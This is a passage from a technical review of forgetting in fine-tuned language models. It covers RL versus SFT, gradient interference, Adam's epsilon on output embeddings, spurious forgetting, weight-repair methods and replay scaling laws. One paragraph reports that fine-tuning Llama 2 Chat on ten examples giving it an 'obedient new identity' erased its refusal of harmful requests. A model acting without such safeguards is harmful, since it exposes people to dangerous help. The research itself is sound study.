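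The instruction to reason about uncertainty explains only part of the improvement. Giving the same instruction to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reduced its calibration error on the other tests from 0.46 to 0.39, while the model trained with the confidence reward reached 0.26 without that reasoning.

In a parallel experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues preceded RL with a short round of SFT on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek R1. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on tests outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT. This short round of SFT may have damaged unrelated skills more than all of the RL training did.

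Adding a term to the reward doesn't always help this much. The length limits and format bonus that Fu and colleagues tried had mixed results. Calibration was easier to repair because the added term measured calibration itself.

### Reward strength at equal drift

More training against a reward often does more damage, but it also moves the model further from its starting point. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of this drift, one would have to vary the strength of the reward while keeping the drift constant.

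With a single reward, this is impossible at the optimum. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the same way as dividing the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by 10, because $\pi^*$ depends on the two only through the ratio $r/\beta$.

As $r/\beta$ grows, the target moves along a single path, and its KL divergence from the starting model increases in both directions. Two fully trained models whose rewards differ only in strength are therefore the same model if they have drifted equally far. In GRPO without a KL penalty, the strength of the reward has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

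Real training stops short of the optimum, so two runs could still drift equally far by different routes and lose different skills. Gao and colleagues come closest to testing this. They found that the strength of the penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL, but nobody has shown the same for unrelated skills. Ouyang and colleagues, and Ivison and colleagues, compare benchmark scores across penalty strengths without matching the models for drift. Lin and colleagues compare methods at equal reward and show that a high reward doesn't require a fixed amount of damage.

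Changing the reward, rather than strengthening it, can change the result at equal drift. In Gao's experiments, a larger reward model led to better answers at the same KL. Preference data's effect on coding and the confidence term's effect on calibration may be further examples, but neither team compared models at equal drift.

The evidence therefore suggests that pressure from the reward does harm mainly by moving the model further from its starting point, while the content of the reward influences which skills suffer. InstructGPT is a reason not to rely on drift alone as an explanation. A KL penalty strong enough to lower the reward substantially still failed to restore reading comprehension, perhaps because SFT had done part of the damage before RL began, and because the penalty was not applied to the kind of text those tests use.

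## What changes inside the network?

Drift during training on a new task can hurt an old skill only if the two skills depend on some of the same weights. French's review attributed the collapse of the small addition network to this sharing. Researchers can measure the effect of sharing with a little calculus.

### How a step on one task changes another

A task's gradient lists how fast its loss rises as each weight increases. Training on task A moves the weights a small step against A's gradient, from $\theta$ to $\theta - h\,g_A$, where $h$ is the step size. The loss on another task, B, then changes by approximately

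$$\Delta L_B \approx -h\; g_A\cdot g_B.$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is positive, the step also improves B. If it is negative, the step makes B worse, which researchers call interference.

Suppose a network has two weights, the step size is 0.01, and the gradient of A's loss is $g_A = (3, 1)$. One gradient step on A lowers A's loss by about 0.1. If the gradient of B's loss is $g_B = (-2, 1)$, the dot product is −5 and the same step raises B's loss by about 0.05. If $g_B = (-1, 3)$, the gradients are at right angles, so their dot product is zero and B's loss stays the same to first order.

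The next term in the approximation is $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,g_A^\top H_B\,g_A$, where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. It matters most for skills the model has mastered, because their average gradient is close to zero and the first term nearly vanishes. Once a step on A moves the weights away from the minimum of B's loss, B's gradient is no longer zero, and a second step in the same direction raises B's loss through the first term too. So interference can build up during training even if there was none at the start.

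*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It sorted questions into those a model could answer and those it couldn't, then trained the model on the second set. Among the known questions whose gradients opposed those of the new ones, the model mostly forgot the third with the strongest opposition. The harmful steps that Shenfeld and colleagues found in ParityMNIST fit the same account. The researchers measured only the angle between each step and the harmful direction, so step length alone doesn't explain the link with drift.

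*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the interference from learning new facts to overlap in meaning. Its experiments on synthetic facts varied overlap and scale separately to compare three explanations. If supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer whether or not it knew, any unknown facts should do similar damage. If the model were running out of storage, the damage should spread widely and grow with the number of facts. If overlapping representations were the cause, the damage should mainly affect entities with similar meanings.

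### Can the first step predict the whole run?

In principle, a developer could use gradients at the start of training to predict which facts a model will forget. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried a version of this on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They protected 64 facts per experiment and tracked each fact's margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

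Researchers nudged the weights in eight directions taken from the margins' gradients, replayed the training, and recorded how each margin responded. A linear model built from these responses predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data.

On the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked the predictions only up to a displacement of 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact takes a displacement of about 1.4, or 18 times as far. Random variation between training batches alone moves the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps.

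A more modest use of the same measurements worked better. Let $a$ be how far a fact's margin stayed above a boundary near zero during one trial run, and let $R$ limit how much changes in the measured responses during that run could affect the margin. If $R$ is smaller than $a$, the chance that another run, with the examples in a different order, takes the margin below the boundary is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\,\big[V + c\,(a-R)/3\big]}\right),$$

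where $V$ is the estimated variance from random batches and $c$ limits the effect of any single step. With $a = 0.5$, $V = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, the bound is 1.2% if the responses never change, but 42% if $R = 0.3$.

When Su and Zhang ignored $R$, they could certify 81.0% of facts as having less than a 5% risk of being forgotten, but the bound failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. Including $R$ cut the certified share to 23.8%, and the models forgot none of the certified facts in 34,256 checks. The mathematical guarantee covers only a linear stand-in for the model, so the absence of forgetting in those checks is an empirical result.

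The result is also narrower than it sounds, because the method needs a complete trial run and leaves out every fact forgotten during that run. It therefore predicts only whether reshuffling the data would endanger a surviving fact, which is much easier than predicting whether fine-tuning will endanger a fact in the first place. All these runs used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the optimiser most developers use, the responses stopped scaling linearly after about ten steps.

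### Comparing networks before and after

Huan and colleagues compared the internals of 14-billion-parameter Qwen models before and after training them on mathematics. They reduced the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, to their two main directions of variation and measured how far the average moved. The table includes a second SFT model, trained on solutions that the teacher wrote with its long reasoning mode switched off.

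| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on tasks with little reasoning | Score on tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

Huan and colleagues emphasise that RL moved the hidden states least, but the size of this movement doesn't explain the losses. On the tasks where SFT reduced performance, the RL model and the first SFT model moved the hidden states almost equally far, yet their scores differed by 32 points. The second SFT model moved them three times as far as the first and scored higher than it did.

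The changes in token probabilities are more informative. Huan and colleagues took the answers each tuned model wrote and checked how highly the starting model ranked the same tokens. The average change in rank was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for the second SFT model. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model wrote 14 tokens whose rank had changed. An SFT model wrote 158, partly because its response was longer, and these included "Hmm", "Alternatively" and six copies of "Wait". The SFT model seems to have applied patterns from mathematics to a request that didn't need them.

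Shenfeld and colleagues compared representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, which neither training method had targeted. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs keep the same relations to one another, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, with similar accuracy on the new task. However, changes in hidden activations predicted forgetting poorly in ParityMNIST.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for the attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model uses to answer chemistry questions. Their method learns which heads to overwrite with activity from an altered prompt, such as one with the answer letters swapped, to change the model's answer. It identified a circuit of 297 heads in the starting model. About 68% of these heads were still in the circuit after RL, and 52% after SFT.

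Those percentages should be compared with chance, because the circuits are so large that even random sets of heads would overlap a lot. A random set the size of the SFT circuit would contain 46% of the original heads, and one the size of the RL circuit would contain 51%. By that comparison, SFT preserved hardly any of the original selection, unless the search itself picks rather different heads each time. Running the search twice on an unchanged model would show how much its results vary.

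The RL run also started from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT with SFT followed by RL, not with RL alone. The circuits are for chemistry, the new task. A head that matters for chemistry may not matter for the coding or common-sense skills that the model might lose, so the study provides little evidence about where those losses came from, even in the one model it covers.

### Does RL change only a few weights?

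*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in released models, RL and preference training had left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by RL and preference training were spread over nearly every layer. When the team retrained two models, updating only those weights, the results were almost identical to the original fine-tuned models. If RL changes so few weights, it might leave most old skills intact.

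Number precision offers a more mundane explanation for the sparsity. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding discards any change of less than half that. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

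So RL makes many small changes, and coarse rounding hides most of them. The resulting sparsity doesn't seem to protect old skills. A SimPO model in Mukherjee's collection kept 86.5% of its weights unchanged, yet SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers close to what the model would write, which fits with the small changes.

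### Holding parts of the network still

None of these comparisons shows that a particular change in the network caused the loss of a particular skill. To test that, researchers have to prevent the change and see whether the skill is still lost.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) estimated which components four small models relied on for tasks such as translation, question answering and judging sentiment. The layers that fine-tuning changed most were often not the ones that mattered most. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, training on one generally hurt performance on the other, and the loss was larger when the two relied on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the loss.

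In the most detailed experiments, Han, Song and Park (2026, *A Deafening Silence*) trained small English-centred models on 40 million tokens of Korean and defined forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. They then repeated the training many times, each time holding one group of weights at its starting values.

The output embeddings turned out to be the important group. A model has one output-embedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. Han and colleagues froze the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to tokens that rarely occur in the Korean text. The table compares this with freezing the same number of weights in the body (everything except the input and output embeddings) and with freezing the body weights in the highest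 of three gradient bands. Each cell gives the share of forgetting prevented, then the change in how much the model learned.

| Model | Output embeddings, smallest gradients | Equally many body weights | Body weights, highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4% / +5.2% | 11.2% / +7.5% | 56.3% / −40.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7% / +2.0% | 0.4% / +0.2% | 43.8% / −23.8% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0% / +0.1% | 2.9% / −0.4% | 57.0% / −13.5% |
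| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3% / +1.6% | 4.4% / −0.4% | 25.5% / −1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51.0% / +4.4% | 12.3% / −9.4% | 26.8% / −36.3% |

Between 31% and 51% of the forgetting therefore depends on changes to vectors that the model didn't need to change at all. Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting and learning occupy different parts of the network, which goes a bit far. In three of the five models, freezing the high-gradient body weights prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did. It also prevented a good deal of learning. What sets the output embeddings apart is that protecting them costs nothing. (The shares needn't add up to 100%, because freezing one group affects what the others do.)

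### Why unused tokens move so far

When the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for the output embedding $w_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to $t$, $h$ is the hidden state, and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is never correct. At every position, training pushes its vector slightly away from $h$, and nothing ever pulls it back.

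Korean and English text can produce opposed gradients for an English word's output vector. In English text where the word is correct, the gradient is $-(1-p_t)$ times the hidden state, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the word. In Korean text, where the word is incorrect, the gradient is $p_t$ times the hidden state. If the English and Korean hidden states point in broadly similar directions, the dot product of the two gradients is negative. However, $p_t$ may be one in a million during the Korean training, which makes the dot product tiny, and plain gradient descent would barely move the vector.

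Adam removes that protection. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is the average gradient, and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the gradient's root-mean-square size. The small constant $\epsilon$, normally $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is always $10^{-7}$, the fraction is about 0.91. If it is always 0.01, the fraction is almost exactly 1. Adam moves the two weights nearly the same distance, although one gradient is 100,000 times the other. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel in $\hat m$, but the gradients for an unused word don't cancel because they always push in the same direction.

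The vectors moved as this account predicts. A single shared direction explained 66% to 81% of the movement for tokens absent from the Korean text, compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens.

To counter this, Han and colleagues raise $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone. The weight with a gradient of $10^{-7}$ then moves about a thousandth of a full step, while the one with a gradient of 0.01 still moves 99% of a full step. In seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this prevented 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting. The change generally did not impair learning, though results for the 410-million-parameter model varied widely between random seeds. Freezing the vectors of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times worked about equally well, which supports the explanation. Attempts to repair the same vectors after training recovered less than 5% of what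 was lost.

Raising $\epsilon$ also helped on ordinary benchmarks. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematical text with a little old data mixed in, its average score on five tests fell from 65.9% to 62.7%, but only to 65.4% with a raised $\epsilon$.

LoRA offers another check because it normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues also trained these embeddings, at the same learning rate, forgetting in the Qwen model rose 23-fold. Raising $\epsilon$ removed 91% of the forgetting.

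### Ordinary instruction tuning is different

Korean is an extreme choice of training data. With the Pythia models' vocabulary, about 63% of the tokens in the old test text were rare in the Korean data, compared with 56% in the code data and 34% in the mathematics data. The 410-million-parameter model's loss on old text rose by 0.66 nats after training on Korean, 0.08 after code and 0.04 after mathematics. A higher learning rate inflated the Korean figure, perhaps fourfold, but it would still be the largest without that inflation.

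Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, damaged different parts of the network. Freezing the output embeddings prevented at most 2.7% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models, while freezing the MLP layers, which process each token's hidden state separately, prevented 28% and 40%. English instructions use much the same words as the old text, so the vectors for those words get pulled up as well as pushed down, and the movements mostly cancel.

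Old skills are harder to protect in the MLP layers because new skills use the same weights. Freezing these layers reduced learning by 4% to 6% in the Pythia models and by 15% in Qwen. A larger $\epsilon$ for the whole body prevented about a third of the forgetting in both models tested. It did not reduce learning in Qwen, but it reduced learning by 6.7% in Pythia 1.4B.

Results on KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction set, show that the vocabulary matters more than the instruction format. Raising $\epsilon$ on the output embeddings prevented 30% to 43% of the forgetting from KoAlpaca training, compared with 6% to 15% for Alpaca. However, freezing the attention layers during KoAlpaca training also prevented 43% of the forgetting in the smaller Pythia model, with almost no loss of learning. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention has a separate role.

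Most of the fine-tuning that causes trouble in practice, such as SFT on English mathematics solutions, is more like fine-tuning on Alpaca than fine-tuning on Korean. So although forgetting is best understood in the output embeddings, in these cases it probably happens mainly elsewhere in the network.

The same algebra suggests that RL should change the vectors of unused tokens less. Each sampled answer shifts an unused token's vector in proportion to the answer's weight, and GRPO's weights sum to zero across the group. The shifts cancel exactly at the first token, where all the answers share one hidden state, but only partly at later tokens. Han and colleagues did not run RL, so this remains a prediction.

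### Interference and drift together

Interference doesn't compete with drift as an explanation. It determines how much a given amount of drift on the new task hurts everything else.

Suppose two weights matter equally to the new task, but only the first matters to the old one. Changing either weight by the same amount might produce a drift of 0.02 nats on the new task, but only changing the first would disturb the old task. The overlap between the tasks therefore determines $c$, the ratio of old-task to new-task KL in the analysis by Hossen and colleagues.

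A remedy that only limits movement limits both weights alike. On the Qwen model trained on Korean, a KL penalty on the new text prevented 96% of the forgetting, but also at least 95% of the learning. Penalising the distance between the old and new weights prevented 64% of the forgetting and 15% of the learning. Raising $\epsilon$ on the output embeddings prevented 69.5% of the forgetting without reducing the learning.

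The comparison by Han and colleagues is good evidence, though not proof, that where a model drifts matters as well as how far. They gave the runs the same amount of training data but did not match them for drift, so the runs with a raised $\epsilon$ may also have drifted less. A cleaner test would compare runs with equal drift on the new task and different overlap with the old one. If the amount of drift alone determined the damage, those runs would show equal forgetting.

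## Is the skill erased, or only no longer used?

Interference explains how training on one task can raise the loss on another, but a higher loss doesn't show that the network has lost the old skill. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the weights that carried the skill, or it may have left them mostly intact and changed when the model uses the skill.

If the skill is erased, the model needs roughly as much training to relearn it as it did to learn it the first time, and no change of prompt will help. A skill that the model has only stopped using should return with a different prompt, a few training steps or a small edit to the weights. Wei and colleagues saw this kind of recovery when they forced their instruction-trained models to begin with a derivation, and the models solved more mathematics problems again.

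### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that the skill remains but is no longer used. A prompt rarely states its task, so the model has to infer it from the wording. They argue that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. They reworded prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same skill, for example by translating them into another language. This brought back some lost abilities without changing the weights.

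Bayes' rule shows how a skill could disappear and return in this way:

$$\frac{P(\text{old task}\mid x)}{P(\text{new task}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{old task})}{P(x\mid \text{new task})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{old task})}{P(\text{new task})}.$$

Suppose a prompt $x$ is four times as likely under the old task as under the new one, and the model's prior odds between the two tasks are even. The model then picks the old task with probability 80%. If fine-tuning shifts the prior odds to 36 to 1 for the new task, that probability falls to 10%. Rewording the prompt so that it is 324 times as likely under the old task raises the probability to 90%, although the model's ability to do the old task never changed.

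Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, measured a similar effect with facts about invented people. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves. They taught a small language model about one group of people whose answers came from the first half and another group whose answers came from the second. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

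Recall of the first group's facts fell from 100% to 12%, but the correct answer still ranked first among first-half answers for 86% of those facts. The model had started to favour second-half answers for everyone, rather than mixing up the old facts.

Recall of the old facts then partly returned as training continued on the new people alone, before slowly declining. Nobody had shown the model the old facts again, so the ones it recalled must have survived the collapse. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a change shared by all old facts about the same attribute. Subtracting that average change from the scores of the possible answers removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

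### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) called a loss of performance without a loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting". They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

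The researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the new training recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and a copy from the end recovered to 96%. Learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so the model must have kept almost all of the facts it was tested on.

Retaining the knowledge did not ensure that the network used it. Freezing the input embeddings and the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, still far below 96%.

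Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it further on ten examples of refusals, each used ten times, raised the score to about 99%.

This second recovery is weaker evidence than the first. Refusing is one general behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model that never had it. The score also counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The same doubt applies to the Llama models in the CapTrack experiments, whose instruction following mostly recovered with DPO after SFT. The preference data could have restored the skill or taught it again.

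### Why quick relearning proves little

A skill that returns after a few training steps may just be easy to learn. To rule this out, a researcher has to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. If the fine-tuned model needs fewer training steps than that model, this is evidence that the skill survived fine-tuning.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) makes this comparison with invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned a given fact. Others were trained on the same name and answer just as often, but never together. All the copies were then trained on a stream of new facts until the first group had lost most of its advantage, and finally on the original fact.

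The copies that had once learned a fact relearned it faster in all three repetitions of the experiment, but they saved only about 0.7 training steps. Facts that were new to the model took a median of about four steps, so earlier learning reduced the number of steps by around 18%. Without this comparison, relearning a fact in a few steps would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

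Zheng and colleagues tested their model on different questions from those used in retraining. This works well for unrelated facts but less well for a skill like algebra, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others. Testing for that kind of skill requires a comparison with a model that never had it. Zhou cites such a comparison by Lee and colleagues, who trained a capable model to behave like a model that had never had the capability. The once-capable model still regained the capability faster than the other model learned it.

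### Removing part of the weight change

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a tuned model without any data or training. They subtract the starting weights from the tuned weights, one matrix at a time, and write the difference as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{start}} = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i v_i^\top$ is a pattern, a matrix built from two vectors, and the singular value $s_i$ is its strength. The method keeps only the patterns whose strength is above a threshold, about 2.86 times the median for a square matrix. In one Llama matrix, this kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. The reasoning is that learning the task produces a few strong patterns, while random variation between training batches produces many weak ones that serve no purpose and can damage other skills.

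They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each and tested all 14 models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. On average, the repair reversed 80.9% of the damage and kept 73.1% of the improvements. It also kept 97.3% of the score on the target task. That figure overstates how much of the gain survived, because the model already had part of that score before fine-tuning. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, keeping 97.3% of the score would mean losing about a tenth of the gain.

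The largest recovery came after training on medical questions. That training cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair raised it to 81.6% without lowering the medical score. A drop to nearly zero looks more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of arithmetic. The same training raised Qwen's HellaSwag score from 50.6% to 87.8%, which also suggests that the form of its answers had changed.

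The repair worked less well after training on WikiQA, a task about finding answers to questions. It reversed only 29% of Qwen's decline on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also lowered the score on a science test from the tuned model's 89.9% to 78.7%, below the starting model's 86.4%.

A plain average of the starting and tuned weights, a method already used in RLHF, reversed 76.3% of the damage and kept 97.5% of the target-task score. On GSM8K after medical training, it reached 85.9% and beat the spectral method. The spectral method's main advantage was that it kept more of the improvements on other benchmarks, where averaging kept only 55.8%. The results therefore give little reason to think that the weak patterns cause most of the damage.

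Palit and colleagues even got good results from the opposite edit. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people, then removed only the strongest pattern from the change in each matrix. The table shows recall of old and new facts. Recall of old facts was 87% before fine-tuning.

| Training steps | Old facts: tuned | Old facts: edited | New facts: tuned | New facts: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
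| 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. The strongest pattern probably did the harm here because all the new facts pushed the model towards the same set of answers. But that pattern also contained much of what the model had newly learned, so removing it reduced performance on the new task far more than the spectral method did.

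Neither edit proves that the tuned model still contained the old skill, because both use the starting weights. Subtracting the whole weight change would restore every skill, even if fine-tuning had erased it completely. Palit and colleagues have stronger evidence that the skill survived, because their edit removed only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change, and the one pattern it removed per matrix is unlikely to hold hundreds of separate facts. The spectral method discards most of the patterns, so it may bring back skills by restoring much of the original network.

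### Correcting the output instead

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave all the tuned weights as they are. They add a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, which reads the hidden states and corrects the last one before the model chooses a token:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}.$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt. It should be near 0 for the target task, so that the model's behavior there doesn't change, and near 1 for general questions. A second network generates the side network's weights from the average change in the model's hidden states on 150 general prompts. It learns from nine tuned models, so it can repair a tenth model without further training.

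The main test used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned with LoRA on contract classification, requests to a voice assistant, or reading comprehension. The table averages the scores over those three tasks. (MBPP is another test of short Python programs.)

| Test | Qwen: start / tuned / repaired | Llama: start / tuned / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 51.4 / 52.8 / 63.8 | 54.7 / 44.5 / 52.6 |
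| MMLU | 71.8 / 60.5 / 64.7 | 64.0 / 28.3 / 31.7 |
| MATH | 39.3 / 12.3 / 38.4 | 19.9 / 0.0 / 9.5 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 / 25.2 / 41.1 | 36.6 / 8.5 / 19.3 |
| MBPP | 63.8 / 29.2 / 40.6 | 47.6 / 8.9 / 22.9 |
| Average of 15 tests | 63.3 / 54.0 / 61.2 | 57.1 / 45.3 / 51.2 |

Tang and colleagues report that the repaired models reached 93.4% of the starting models' average and kept 99.5% of their score on the target tasks. But the tuned models were already at about 82% of that average before the repair. The repair recovered about 78% of the loss in Qwen and half of it in Llama.

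Some of this recovery may be new learning. The repair networks were trained on labelled questions for the same 15 benchmarks, and Qwen's repaired science score is 12 points above where it started. It seems unlikely that such a small side network added the ability to solve over a third of the MATH problems, so most of that skill had probably survived. Applying the same repair to a model that never had the skill would show how much of the gain comes from new learning.

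Failed repairs are just as hard to interpret, because they don't prove that a skill is gone. After training on reading comprehension, Llama scored slightly above its starting level on two science tests, but its MMLU score fell from 64.0% to 33.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The science tests score the text of each answer, whereas MMLU normally asks for a letter. The model had probably stopped responding well to lettered options, yet the repair raised its MMLU score only to 38.5%.

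### Losses that do not come back

The losses that reversed most easily were in behaviour that many prompts share, such as answering a type of question, refusing harmful requests or writing out a solution. A single change can disable or restore such behaviour across all those prompts. Recall of separate facts is harder to restore, because training on new facts gradually damages each old one in its own way. After 400 steps, the edited OLMo model's recall of old facts was still 17 points lower than before fine-tuning.

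Replaying a few old facts helps only with the part of the damage that the old facts share. Palit and colleagues tested this in a simplified model by mixing 16 of 128 old facts into the new training. At the worst point of the collapse, recall of the other old facts was 50%, compared with 17% without replay. By the end of training the gap was smaller, at 62% compared with 54%.

Recovery sometimes fails after deliberate unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose particular knowledge. In most experiments in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), retraining on as little as 10% of the removed material restored performance. But one method, which changed only the most influential weights, caused losses that looked irreversible when the retraining used unrelated data. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five removed topics for 1,000 steps brought back only 9 of 60 answers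 on the other three. Unlike unlearning, ordinary fine-tuning has no training term that pushes the model away from its old answers, so these results show that lasting loss is possible but not that it is common.

Long training on very different text may also do lasting damage. When Han and colleagues trained on Korean, repairing the output embeddings afterwards recovered very little, though a different repair might have done better. Very small models may also lack room for both old and new knowledge. *Forgetting in Language Models* concludes that learning without forgetting requires enough capacity. However, most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and it estimated capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring how much information the models stored.

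## How much do the data mixture, the step size and the starting model matter?

A developer can keep the SFT objective and still reduce the damage to other skills from tens of points to almost nothing. The main ways to do this are to mix in old data, take smaller steps or train fewer weights. How much these help depends partly on the starting model.

### A small share of old data

Replay mixes data from a model's earlier training into the new training, as the InstructGPT team did during RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues measured how much replay ordinary fine-tuning needs. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on text from 12 domains, including scientific papers, code and emails. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the new text from 300,000 to 30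 million tokens and the share of pretraining data in the mixture from 0% to 5%. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text at the point where the model best predicts unseen text from the new domain.

One formula fits the results:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each domain. More new text causes more forgetting because the model can train for longer before it overfits, and so moves further from the starting model. Mixing in pretraining data has the same effect in the formula as making the model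 $1+Bp$ times larger.

For a collection of mathematics problems, the fitted values are $A=389$, $B=9{,}135$, $E=0.06$, $\alpha=0.74$ and $\beta=0.44$. Take the smallest model, with 41 million parameters, and 30 million new tokens. Without replay, the middle term is

$$389\times\frac{(3\times10^7)^{0.44}}{(4.1\times10^7)^{0.74}} \approx 1.76,$$

so the loss rises by about 1.82 nats per token. With 1% of pretraining data, $1+Bp$ is about 92. The middle term shrinks by a factor of $92^{0.74}$, or about 28, and the total rise is only 0.12 nats. The same calculation for other shares and for the largest model gives these predicted rises:

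| Share of pretraining data | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

At 1%, the constant $E$ makes up about half of the remaining rise in loss for the smallest model and nearly all of it for the largest. $E$ has little to do with the new text. Continuing to train on pretraining data alone would also raise the loss slightly, because the fine-tuning learning rate is higher than the learning rate at the end of pretraining.

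Replay helps most when the new text is unlike the old. For Wikipedia articles, $B$ is 287, so mixing in 1% pretraining data has the same effect as using a model less than four times as large. But training on Wikipedia also does much less harm without replay. The formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.17 nats for the smallest model.

It is surprising that 1% is enough, because in the two-mode model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 1% of old data would preserve only a 1% share of old behaviour. Language models probably keep far more because, unlike the two-mode model, they can respond differently to different kinds of text.

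The absolute amount of pretraining data can be small too. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best loss on the new domain. But in a long run with very little pretraining text, the model sees the same passages many times and overfits to them, which weakens the protection. Replay hardly changed the best loss on the new domain, although the model took more steps to reach it.

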